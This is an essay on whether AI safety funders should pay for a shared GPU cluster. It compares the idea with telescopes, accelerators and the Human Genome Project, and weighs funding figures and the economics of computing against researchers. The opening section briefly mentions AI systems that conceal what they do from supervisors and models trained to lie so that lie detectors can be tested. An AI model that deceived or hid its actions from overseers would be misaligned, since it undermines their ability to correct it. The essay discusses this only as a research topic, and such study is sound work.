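# Big science facilities as a precedent for shared AI safety compute

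## How equipment-heavy science is organised, and why AI safety funders look to it

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers work on misuse, such as a chatbot helping someone make a weapon. Others study systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, or that conceal what they are doing from the people supervising them. The researchers work in AI companies, universities, government institutes and a growing number of nonprofits. Donors fund most of the nonprofit work, and in 2026 they began to expect far more money than the field has ever handled. One proposal is to spend it on computing equipment that many research groups would share, as astronomers share a telescope.

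### What safety researchers use computing for

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means running a very large amount of text or other data through the network and adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the output. The arithmetic is simple and repetitive, and a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed to draw images for video games, can do thousands of these calculations at once. A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, so a group that keeps eight GPUs busy for a day uses 192 GPU-hours. Equal numbers of GPU-hours can represent very different amounts of computing, since a new chip does several times as much work in an hour as a five-year-old one.

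Safety researchers train small models from scratch because these take little enough compute to retrain many times, changing one ingredient each time to see what causes a behaviour. They also fine-tune finished models, giving them further training on a narrow set of examples. A team might train a model to lie, for example, to test whether a lie detector works. Other teams record the numbers passing through a network as it runs and look for patterns that correspond to a concept or an intention. Evaluations put a model through hundreds or thousands of test tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Researchers also increasingly use research agents, AI models that write code, launch experiments and report the results, so one person can use as much computing as a whole team once did.

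A shared GPU cluster would cover only part of a safety group's computing bill. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights private and sell access by the token (a word or a fragment of one), so outsiders must pay the maker to test those models or use them as agents. Studying a model's internals requires the weights, so most outsiders can do this only with models whose developers have published them. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, by Resolution, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, lists spending on both tokens for AI-assisted reasoning and GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments. It rules out large training runs.

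### How other sciences share expensive equipment

Big science is research that depends on equipment too expensive for one group or university to own. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, an essay by a writer who works in philanthropy, gives examples ranging from microscopes at tens of millions of dollars to synchrotrons (ring-shaped machines that produce intense X-rays) at a billion. Governments and donors have usually paid for such equipment. According to the essay, this is because it costs a lot to build, each additional use costs little, and no single institution would keep it busy, so none builds it alone even though many would benefit.

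Scientists have organised such equipment in three main forms. In a large collaboration, hundreds or thousands of people build and run one experiment and share its data, as physicists do at the detectors of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. A user facility is run by permanent staff and open to outside researchers, who apply for time on it. Most large telescopes, X-ray sources and national supercomputers work this way. A production centre keeps its equipment for its own staff, who use it for one defined goal, as the sequencing centres of the Human Genome Project did. Some projects combine these forms. At the collider, for example, laboratory staff run the accelerator while separate collaborations run the detectors.

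However a facility is organised, the people in charge deal with the same few quantities. Capital cost is the cost of building or buying the equipment, and operating cost is the yearly cost of running it, in electricity, repairs and salaries. An allocation is a stated amount of time on the equipment awarded to a project. For example, the Kempner Institute at Harvard offers faculty members up to 64 GPUs on its AI cluster for up to 30 days, or at most 46,080 GPU-hours.

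Oversubscription is the time requested divided by the time available. An observatory with 300 nights available and requests for 1,200 has an oversubscription of four and must turn down three of every four nights requested. Utilisation is the share of available time in which the equipment is in use. Both numbers are easy to misread, because applicants can request more time than they need and a chip can be kept busy with unnecessary jobs.

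The essay's economic argument applies only partly to GPUs. A research group can't buy part of a synchrotron, but it can buy eight GPUs or rent one for an afternoon from a commercial cloud company. A shared cluster therefore has to be better than buying or renting separately, whereas most astronomers had no comparable alternative to shared telescopes.

### How much money there is

The comparison with big science is coming up now because funding for AI safety is expected to grow. The 1 November edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by the nonprofit grantmaking platform Manifund, covers thirteen funders. Its figures, which Manifund describes as often best guesses, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

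| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32M | about $138M |

Some of this money is counted twice, since one funder may give through another. A bigger doubt is the $1 billion for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In its longer write-up, Manifund describes that sum as an allocation to catastrophic risks, which include more than AI. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all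 its causes. Roughly half of that goes to global health charities, according to The Next Web (2026), so AI safety could receive the full $1 billion only if farm animal welfare and all other causes got almost nothing. The 2026 grants that Manifund could identify by name or amount total a little over $500 million. Using that figure instead of the $1 billion brings the field's 2026 total to about $1.4 billion, still more than double the year before.

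The OpenAI Foundation, which gave the field nothing in 2025, accounts for a little under a third of this expected growth, and most of the rest comes from established funders. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the other big funders had been in the field for a long time. The much larger sums expected after 2026 would come from shareholders in AI companies. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued at $112 billion at the listing price. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The other large pool is the 26% of OpenAI held by the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026)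 put that stake at about $130 billion, while *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* put it at $180 billion.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, the most widely quoted total. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, told Smith that spending a tenth of such assets each year would mean roughly $40 billion a year. That sum would cover every cause from malaria to housing, and there are good reasons to expect less. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 conversation, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that the wealthy have tended to give 1% or 1.5% a year, which on $370 billion is $4 billion to $6 billion. But he added that donors who believe advanced AI is a few years away have a strong reason to spend before it arrives.

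Anthropic describes its founders' giving pledge as voluntary and revocable in its own filing, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The company separately plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, but Olson reported that much of Anthropic's safety research will stay inside the company and that the fund is meant for other kinds of giving, possibly including help with AI's effects on jobs.

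The most explicit forecast for AI safety alone is a scenario model from July 2026, *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026). It starts from the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Anthropic founders' wealth, then reduces both to account for how much the holders can sell, how much they pay out each year, and what share goes to AI safety in a strict sense. In the base case, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays near that level until 2035. The model estimates that the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028, and unspent funds reach about $20 billion by 2032.

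PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and its starting point looks low. It counts $0.22 billion of funding in 2025, well under half of Manifund's tally for the same year, and giving in 2026 has probably already passed the model's estimate of what the field can absorb in 2028. Its $221.5 billion valuation of the OpenAI Foundation's stake is 70% above Olson's. The exact figures deserve little trust, but the gap between money and the capacity to use it is easier to believe because people who work in the field also describe it.

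### Too few people to spend it on

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of what organisations had written about hiring, found no shortage of beginners. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in 2026, and many of those programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The field is short of senior researchers who can supervise them, experienced managers who can run a growing organisation, and grantmakers, who decide where donations go. A post on the blog The Counterfactual put the number of grantmakers in the whole field at 30 to 60, and noted that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave out $140 million in 2025 with three investigators. Its author concluded that research could not absorb billions, and proposed spending most of the money on media campaigns and politics. The post also includes dedicated computing clusters for safety work in a plan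 for recruiting senior researchers.

A donor in this position looks for things that money can buy without first finding hundreds of good people. *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* states the rule directly: seek out uses where capital itself is the bottleneck. Its own examples are financial, such as a reinsurer for AI accidents, and a research cluster isn't among them. Others have applied the same reasoning to computing. A member of staff at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* that funders should pay for AI agents to do safety research at scale. The post describes a grant that grows in steps as the results hold up:

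- $5 million, of which $3 million goes on computing
- $14 million, of which $10 million goes on computing
- $108 million, of which $100 million goes on computing

Computing's share of spending rises from 60% to 93%, while spending on salaries and overhead rises only from $2 million to $8 million. This appeals to funders who can't find enough people to hire. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* adds that equipment is also attractive because it can test many ideas, so funders don't have to judge in advance which is right.

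Actual grants are more cautious. Coefficient Giving made $52 million of Resolution's $160 million depend on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. A shared cluster would also need staff, at least engineers to run it and reviewers to choose among applicants, and reviewers come from the same small pool as grantmakers.

The proposal closest to a big-science facility is *Just Compute*, a sketch of a nonprofit that would buy advanced chips and give academic and nonprofit researchers time on them through a simple application. Its author hoped it could raise billions. A commenter asked why researchers should prefer time on one organisation's machine to cash, which they could spend at any cloud company or on something they needed more than computing. The author replied that specialising makes administration efficient and gives donors a clear story, but conceded that running a data centre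 was probably too much overhead. Whether machine time is better than cash depends on prices and on what researchers lack. People who propose shared clusters tend to assume, without showing it, that a lack of computing is what holds safety research back.

Shared safety compute, meaning jointly funded computing capacity for several groups doing AI safety research, already exists on a small scale. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, set up a cluster of 256 GPUs that safety researchers could use for free. According to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*, a dedicated team supports the users, which makes the cluster a small user facility.

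### The question, and a machine to test it on

Anyone who wants to build a much larger facility has to decide whether to buy equipment at all, who should run it and for whom, how to budget for its lifetime cost, which requests to accept, and how to judge afterwards whether it was worth the money. Astronomers, physicists and genome scientists have made these decisions many times and recorded the results. Their answers may not all hold for AI safety, where the equipment becomes outdated within a few years and anyone can rent it by the hour.

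A hypothetical machine with 5,000 GPUs could supply at most 43.8 million GPU-hours a year, since a year has 8,760 hours. No cluster reaches its maximum, because chips fail, software needs updating and there are gaps between jobs. At 80% utilisation, the machine would supply about 35 million GPU-hours a year, or 175 million over five years. Its annual supply would be roughly twenty times that of the 256-GPU cluster at the same utilisation, and enough for about 760 of the largest Kempner allocations. If safety groups asked for 105 million GPU-hours in a year, the machine would be oversubscribed by a factor of three, and somebody would have to decide which two-thirds of the requested time to refuse.

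## Finding out whether equipment is what holds the research back

A machine of 5,000 GPUs is worth paying for only if safety researchers would get much more done with it. Telescope builders could usually assume that astronomers would get more done with a new telescope. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* describes astronomy and particle physics as fields with more hypotheses than capacity to test them, and astronomers request several times as many hours on the James Webb Space Telescope as are available. Both fields also hold regular planning exercises (the Decadal Survey in astronomy, Snowmass and P5 in American particle physics) to agree on which new instruments would test the most promising ideas, so they have written down what an instrument is for before anyone asks for money.

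A funder could likewise ask AI safety researchers to list the experiments they have designed but cannot run for lack of computing. A long list would be a good argument for a shared cluster, while a short one would suggest that the field has too few people or ideas, and that most of the cluster's time would go to slightly bigger versions of experiments that already run on small machines.

### How much extra computing could add

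Economists often describe research with a production function, a formula that relates output to the things that go into it. The simplest useful one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

Y is research output, K is computing, L is the number of researchers, and A is how productive they are with what they have. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to computing. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies this function to AI research, with computing as the capital and people in AI-related jobs as the labour.

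When researchers can buy whatever mix of inputs they like, *a* equals computing's share of total spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites US government data showing that labour makes up about 70% of research and development spending, which leaves a share of 0.3 for everything else. That 0.3 covers all industries and includes buildings and materials as well as computers, so it is only a placeholder for AI safety.

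With a = 0.3, doubling computing alone multiplies output by 2^0.3, or 1.23. Doubling the researchers alone multiplies it by 2^0.7, or 1.62. If a field spends $70 million on people and $30 million on computing, doubling its computing would therefore raise its spending by 30% and its output by 23%. Spending the extra $30 million on both in the old proportions would raise output by 30%, so expanding evenly is better as long as there are good people to hire. If there aren't, doubling computing is still better than leaving the money unspent.

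The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that computing and researchers can replace each other fairly easily. To some extent they can. A team with many GPUs can try fifty versions of an experiment and see which works, while a team with few has to think harder about which one to run. But extra GPUs don't choose a good question or notice that a result is an artefact. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas function and 0 when neither can replace the other at all. A constant-elasticity function allows any value:

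Y = A · [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose K and L both start at 1, representing the field's current levels. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. Doubling K makes the bracket 0.3 × ½ + 0.7 = 0.85, and 0.85 to the power −1 is about 1.18, a gain of 18%. The gain shrinks as substitution gets harder, and when σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much even unlimited computing can raise output.

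| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain from doubling computing | Gain from unlimited computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 27% | no ceiling |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 23% | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 18% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 13% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The table's results depend on how much computing researchers start with, though, and more so when σ is low. With σ at 0.5, researchers who began with a quarter as much computing each would gain 46% from a doubling, while those who began with four times as much would gain 5%. A low σ therefore weakens the case for buying a cluster only if researchers already have enough computing. If they are badly short of it, a low σ strengthens the case, because extra staff can't make up for the missing machines.

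The best attempt to measure σ in AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used data on AI companies and got two very different answers. When it counted computing as total research computing, σ was 2.58, which means that computing and researchers replace each other easily. When it counted computing as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense here, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean neither input can replace the other. Both numbers are shaky because much of the variation in the data comes from companies scaling up their training over time.

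The same split probably exists in AI safety. A group that retrains small models can make up for limited computing with more thinking. A group studying behaviour that appears only in very large models can't, and may be unable to do the work without a big allocation. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) warns that if computing replaces scientists less easily than the Cobb-Douglas function assumes, funders may do best to spend more of the money on scientists.

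### What happened when researchers lost or gained equipment

Researchers rarely gain or lose equipment at random, so it is hard to tell whether equipment makes them productive or productive people attract equipment. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) addressed this problem by studying 102 fires, natural disasters, acts of vandalism and technical failures that damaged laboratories between 1980 and 2012. They excluded events that involved human casualties or careless scientists. They then paired each of 244 affected laboratory heads with a scientist elsewhere who had a similar field, career stage and publication record, and compared the pairs for up to 20 years before and after the event.

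The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers, or 18% fewer after weighting by journal standing. They had each been publishing slightly under four papers a year, so the drop was about 0.6 papers a year, and the gap had not closed 15 to 20 years later. Losses below $100,000 had no measurable effect. Working in an undamaged laboratory within a damaged department also had no measurable effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

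The effect depended on what the scientists lost. Those who lost only generic equipment, which they could buy again, were less productive for a couple of years and then largely recovered. Those who lost things they had made themselves, such as custom instruments or specially bred animals, produced about a quarter less impact-weighted work on average and did not recover. Heads of very old laboratories who lost only generic equipment became more productive, presumably because the replacements were newer. Baruffaldi and Gaessler caution that this comparison between types of loss is weaker causal evidence than the main result, since laboratories with a lot of custom equipment may differ in other ways.

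GPUs are among the most generic kinds of research equipment. AI safety's equivalent of the specially bred animals would be a collection of models that a team has trained to misbehave in known ways, or the software it has built for running experiments. The study's main result is therefore weaker support for buying a cluster than it first appears. But it doesn't show that generic equipment is useless. The laboratories recovered because they could replace what they had lost, so their recovery is little evidence about a group that never had enough. In Baruffaldi and Gaessler's model, scientists create custom equipment by spending time with generic equipment, so a team with too few GPUs would also be slower to build its collection of models.

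*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of losing people and equipment by studying the scientists whom Nazi Germany dismissed and the university buildings that Allied bombing destroyed. Losing 10% of the scientists caused a lasting drop in output of 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of the facilities caused a temporary drop of 0.05. If people matter four times as much as equipment, a = 0.2 in the Cobb-Douglas function, and doubling computing would add only 15% to output.

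The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from supercomputers. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied 711 projects in XSEDE, a US programme that gave researchers time on supercomputers. A committee decided how much time each project needed, ignoring how much was available. Every quarter the programme then used a formula to cut the awards to fit the supply, so two projects with the same assessed need could get different amounts. A 10% larger award led to 15% more papers. Researchers with more time also moved to newer and less popular topics. Their papers drew fewer citations but appeared in journals of the same quality.

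Taken literally, that result means an exponent of about 1.5, which is five times the placeholder value and cannot hold for large increases. Some of the effect may come from researchers moving their effort to whichever project got more time. The researchers were also unusual because they had applied to use a supercomputer, a committee had agreed that they needed one, and many of their simulations would not run anywhere else. The study shows that computing helps a lot when people are short of it, but a funder can't learn from it how many safety researchers are.

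### How much computing researchers have

University researchers have little computing equipment. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academics working on AI in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. National systems mostly help the universities that are already strongest. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the top tier of US research universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on these systems. In Australia, *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users of institutions' computing systems, though many of those users do work that doesn't need a GPU.

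In an older survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, more AI researchers named talent than computing, both as a constraint on their choice of projects and as a priority for extra money. According to *Resource Democratization*, which reports the same survey of more than 500 people, academics and industry researchers differed little on this. Those who used the most computing worried about it most.

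Studies of published papers don't settle whether a lack of computing holds research back. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), which reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 first authors, found that papers that used more computing got more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that more computing did not ensure higher impact for papers at leading language-technology conferences. Citations are also a poor guide here, since well-known groups attract both GPUs and readers, and the XSEDE researchers' citations fell when they got more computing time.

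Four GPUs running day and night use about 35,000 GPU-hours a year, so the 5,000-GPU machine's 35 million would match the supply of about a thousand typical academics. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a commenter put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 1,400, and a grantmaker replied that this was probably too low. Many of these people work inside AI companies or on policy and would never use a shared cluster.

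Suppose 350 researchers used the cluster, each starting with four GPUs. It would add the equivalent of about 11 GPUs running constantly per person, almost quadrupling what they had. With a = 0.3, their output would rise by 50% under the Cobb-Douglas function and by 29% with σ at 0.5. Matching that by hiring would take another 100 to 175 equally good researchers with four GPUs each, which would be very hard for the field to do. The estimate depends heavily on the 0.3 and on the new GPU-hours being as useful as the old ones, but it shows that a cluster could be worthwhile even if computing is not the tightest limit.

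### The dispute within AI safety

Safety researchers disagree about whether they are short of computing. A 2025 forum post listing ways to spend very large sums on AI safety reported that researchers outside AI companies mostly didn't feel held back by a lack of computing from day to day, while those inside said they got a lot of value from having huge amounts everywhere. The author guessed that the outsiders weren't being imaginative enough about what they could do, but also blamed a lack of infrastructure and of deals with computing providers, and noted that large experiments are fiddlier and take longer. The post gave a very rough guess that the field could absorb about $100 million a year of extra computing, though its author thought donors had much better options at the time.

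$100 million would be small by industry standards. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $100 million a day. But at $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, the hypothetical machine's yearly output would be worth $70 million to $105 million, so a single facility would use up most or all of what the field could absorb, by the post's estimate.

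Others doubt that computing deserves this much attention. In another forum thread, a participant asked whether spending $5,000 to $50,000 on computing for a safety project was still good value for donors. Someone replied that needing $10,000 of computing would hardly be a reason to drop a worthwhile project, since the people on it cost far more. The first participant answered that under some budgets they had heard about, computing would cost as much as a high annual salary within a month, or even within days.

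Both could be right about different projects. If computing is 5% of a project's cost, the Cobb-Douglas exponent is about 0.05, and doubling the computing raises output by under 4%. If computing is half the cost, doubling it raises output by 41%. But spending shares match the exponent only when people can buy as much as they want, and an academic with no cloud budget spends nothing on the cloud however useful it would be.

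The best reply to surveys in which researchers report no shortage is that researchers plan around the equipment they have. A doctoral student with four GPUs chooses a question that four GPUs can answer, and then truthfully reports no shortage. The XSEDE results support this, because researchers there changed their topics when they got more computing time. But the argument can explain away almost any evidence, since it treats satisfied researchers as people who have forgotten what they are missing. It is therefore a good reason to test whether equipment limits the research, but it doesn't replace the test.

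A third participant in the thread rejected the idea that a lack of computing holds the research back, arguing that AI companies already run plenty of experiments and that experiments with current models don't address the fundamental barriers to making AI systems safe. If so, extra computing would add very little of value, however many papers came out of it.

According to lukeprog, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, the scarce resource is people who can find and vet projects, and a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. A commenter objected that he could name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million immediately. If grantmakers' time is the limit, a cluster is attractive because one investigation could place $100 million a year. That would make it easier for a donor to spend money, but it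 doesn't show that researchers need a cluster more than they need something else.

### How research agents change the answer

The 2025 list had a separate entry for computing to run AI agents that do safety research. Such computing could use almost unlimited money, but the author thought the approach didn't work yet. That judgment is out of date, because agents now do useful alignment work (research on making AI systems behave as people intend), especially where a clear score shows whether a method succeeded.

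Agents raise the demand for computing because they use it themselves and launch experiments that need more of it. Outside groups mostly buy the agents' own computing by the token, so a shared cluster would only have to supply computing for the experiments.

In the production function, agents count as labour, although they are paid for from the computing budget. Suppose they give every researcher the output of four, while the number of GPUs available for experiments stays the same. With σ at 0.5 and a at 0.3, research output roughly doubles rather than quadrupling, because the supply of experimental GPUs now limits it. Doubling that supply would then add 46%, compared with 18% before the agents arrived. Surveys from 2024 and early 2026 can't show this change.

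*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the limits on this process. In its model, AI research consists of many tasks that must all be done, some of them only by humans. Better AI reduces the share of tasks that need humans and makes each unit of computing more productive. But as long as some tasks still need humans, a shortage of people eventually limits what more computing can achieve.

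That matters for the staged grant for automated safety research, in which computing grows about 33-fold while salaries and overhead grow only fourfold. Total spending rises almost 22-fold, but if computing remains a separate input with a = 0.3, output rises less than eightfold. The plan makes sense only if agents can do most of the work that additional staff would have done. Agents can already run and score experiments, but it is less clear how much of the remaining work, such as choosing problems and checking results, still needs a person.

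### Signs of a shortage, and how they mislead

A queue, which is what funders usually look for, doesn't prove that a system is too small. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) reports that on Bede, a system shared by several universities in northern England, users request more time on the newest chips than is available. An older type has spare capacity, and Manchester is encouraging its researchers to apply for it. The queue exists partly because people want the newer chips, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes because they cost the user no more than the old ones.

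A short queue can also mislead, because demand may grow later and because researchers who give up waiting are no longer counted. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on an evaluation of Britain's shared AI supercomputers, which hosted 414 university projects. Capacity met demand in the first phase, but signs of strain appeared as a government fund began giving time to start-ups. In Australia, overstretched supercomputers are forcing academics to use private facilities that may not suit their needs, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026).

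Asking users what they will need has the opposite bias. Salmon also describes a forecast for the UK government in which the country's demand for AI computing rises about thirtyfold by 2031. The survey behind it probably over-represents people who already use national machines, and they have an incentive to ask for more.

The share of its cloud credits (prepaid computing time) that a research group uses is weak evidence of whether it has enough computing. A group that lets credits expire may not need them, but it may also lack an engineer to set up the experiments, or the credits may cover the wrong chips. A group that uses all its credits may not need more, because people find uses for free computing that is about to expire.

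How grantees spend unrestricted cash is better evidence of whether they lack equipment, because they have to choose between computing and salaries. Even so, a group may buy computing because it couldn't find anyone to hire, or hire people because its university has no easy way to pay a cloud company. Organisations also buy equipment they don't use well. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of the enterprises running AI in production said their GPUs sat idle at least half the time. Of all the enterprises surveyed, 63% planned to adopt a new, additional or replacement computing platform within a year.

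A funder can avoid most of these problems by approving a set of safety groups for support and letting each take GPU time or the same value in cash. Among those that chose GPU time, it could use a lottery to give some groups several times more than others and compare what they produced, which would be a deliberate version of the XSEDE cuts. The funder could rent the GPUs for this trial, whereas astronomers have never been able to test whether they needed a whole telescope by renting a tenth of one. Renting 500 GPUs for six months would supply about 1.75 million GPU-hours at 80% utilisation, 1% of what the 5,000-GPU machine would supply over five years.

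Six months might be too short if researchers plan around the equipment they already have. Groups would need to know their allocation well before it starts, so that they could design a project around it instead of running their existing experiments a few more times. The funder should also record what the groups taking cash spent it on. If most of them hired people, the money for a cluster would probably do more good as salaries, but if they couldn't find anyone to hire, the cluster would look like a better use of the money.

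## Choosing between a facility open to outside users and a centre with one mission

If a trial shows that safety groups would make good use of more GPU time, the funder still has to decide who will use the 5,000 GPUs. People who propose shared computing for AI safety usually have a user facility in mind, where outside researchers bring their own questions. But the sequencing of the human genome, one of the clearest successes of big science, was done by production centres whose own staff pursued a single goal.

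### How the Human Genome Project spent its money

The human genome is a string of about three billion chemical units called bases, and sequencing it means working out their order. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to finish in 15 years for $3 billion. It finished in April 2003 and cost the US government $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

Sequencing human DNA took up a small part of that. The National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American work, estimates that the first draft cost about $300 million worldwide and finishing it another $150 million, together roughly a sixth of the US total. Much of the rest went on maps of the chromosomes, the genomes of simpler organisms such as yeast and a small worm, better sequencing methods, software, and studies of the ethical questions.

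The leaders of the Human Genome Project left most of the human sequencing until late because it was too expensive at first. A finished base cost about $10 in 1990, so the whole genome would have cost $30 billion. In 1996 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a pilot phase in which a handful of centres tested whether they could sequence human DNA accurately on a large scale, and at what price. By early 1999 the project had sequenced about 15% of the genome, and NIH then put most of its human sequencing money into three large centres, in St Louis, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Those three, the Sanger Centre in England and a US Department of Energy institute in California produced most of the sequence, although 20 centres in six countries took part. Little more than a year later, the centres had covered over 90% of the genome. By late 2002 a finished base cost less than 9 cents,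 or about $270 million for a whole genome.

The work suited large centres because it repeated the same few steps many thousands of times. Staff broke the DNA into overlapping pieces of about 150,000 bases and located each piece on the map. They then cut each piece into fragments short enough for a machine to read, and software reassembled the fragments by matching their overlaps. Managers could automate each step, measure how often it failed and work on making it cheaper. The centres also shared an accuracy standard of no more than one error in 10,000 bases, so a funder could compare them by price per finished base and move money to the cheapest.

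In February 1996 the leaders of the sequencing centres met in Bermuda and agreed to release stretches of sequence longer than about 1,000 bases to public databases, preferably every day. Scientists normally kept data to themselves until they published a paper. Daily release helped the centres avoid sequencing the same region twice, and it made the sequence harder to patent.

The public genome project's open data also helped a competitor. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome within three years for $200 million to $250 million. Celera skipped most of the mapping by breaking up the whole genome at once and leaving the assembly to computers. The public project moved its deadlines earlier, and the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. Celera had combined the public data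 with its own, and years later the two sides still disagreed about whether its method would have worked without the public data. Celera also restricted the use of its data for a time. In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams found that this reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20% to 30%.

The genome project had an unusually clear product. Each base in the sequence was either right or wrong, every base needed the same procedure, and the job would eventually be finished. Thousands of independent laboratories used the centres' data to study what the genes do, which was a different kind of problem.

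### How accelerators came to serve outside users

Particle accelerators went from serving one mission to serving many users. The US National Research Council's *Cooperative Stewardship* (1999) traces this change through several ways of managing and funding the machines. At first, one agency built a machine for one scientific community. The Department of Energy, for example, paid for both an accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the physics experiments on it, an arrangement that caused few disputes.

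Particle physicists had little use for the X-rays that electrons give off as they travel round a ring, but materials scientists found them very useful. From 1973, materials scientists at Stanford took X-rays from a ring that the physicists ran for their own purposes. The visitors couldn't choose the beam's energy or rely on having a beam at all, which made experiments hard to plan. This continued until 1983, when the Department of Energy began running the Stanford X-ray laboratory for its own users. Safety researchers who depend on spare time on a company's cluster would be in a similar position to the early visitors.

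Sharing the costs among several funders also caused trouble. Four divisions of the Department of Energy split the operating costs of a research reactor at Brookhaven. When one had a tight budget, it cut its contribution, and the others had to make up the difference until they couldn't afford to. The reactor came close to shutting down even though everyone agreed the research was good. If four donors each paid a quarter of a cluster's running costs and one left, the other three would each have to pay a third more. If a second left, the remaining two would each have to pay double their original share.

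The department responded by making one office, the steward, responsible for building, running and upgrading each facility. Other funders could become partners. At the X-ray sources, teams of outside users raised their own money to build an experimental station and in return controlled up to 75% of its time. Other scientists applied for the rest through peer review. At Brookhaven's X-ray source, outside teams staffed 59 of the 72 stations.

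A safety cluster with several donors could copy the steward arrangement almost unchanged: one donor would commit to the fixed costs and the others would pay for additions. The partner-team arrangement would suit a cluster less well. Those teams brought instruments that few other people knew how to build, whereas a team that paid for 500 ordinary GPUs would get little that it couldn't rent elsewhere. A more useful partner would bring software or models it had made for its own experiments and let other users work with them.

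In the late 1990s, Britain tried making researchers who wanted time at a facility compete for funding against every other kind of proposal. The winners received a ticket valued at the full cost of the time. According to the National Research Council, the aim was to bring some market forces into decisions about research. The arrangement is close to letting safety groups choose between GPU time and cash, except that reviewers, rather than the researchers, judge whether the time is worth the money.

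*Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads* (2026), an editorial from Berkeley's Advanced Light Source, describes a lasting difference between colliders and neutron or X-ray sources. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider to answer their own questions about nature, so the machine and the science are inseparable. At a neutron or X-ray source, the scientific question depends on the sample, which might be a protein crystal or a worn battery that a visiting team has prepared. The editorial groups telescopes with colliders, which is only partly right, since a general-purpose telescope also serves hundreds of unrelated projects.

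A centre with one mission can justify its budget more easily than a facility open to outside users. The paper announcing the Higgs boson had close to 3,000 authors, and governments could see at once what they had paid for. Tens of thousands of researchers use neutron and X-ray sources every year, but their results are spread across many papers in many fields. The editorial therefore proposes organising part of these facilities' work around large shared questions.

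An open GPU cluster is much more like an X-ray source than a particle collider. Each team would bring its own models and data, and a donor should expect many modest papers instead of one famous result. But chemists can usually make the samples they bring to an X-ray source, whereas safety researchers can't make the most capable AI models and often can't get them from the companies that do.

### What AI safety already has

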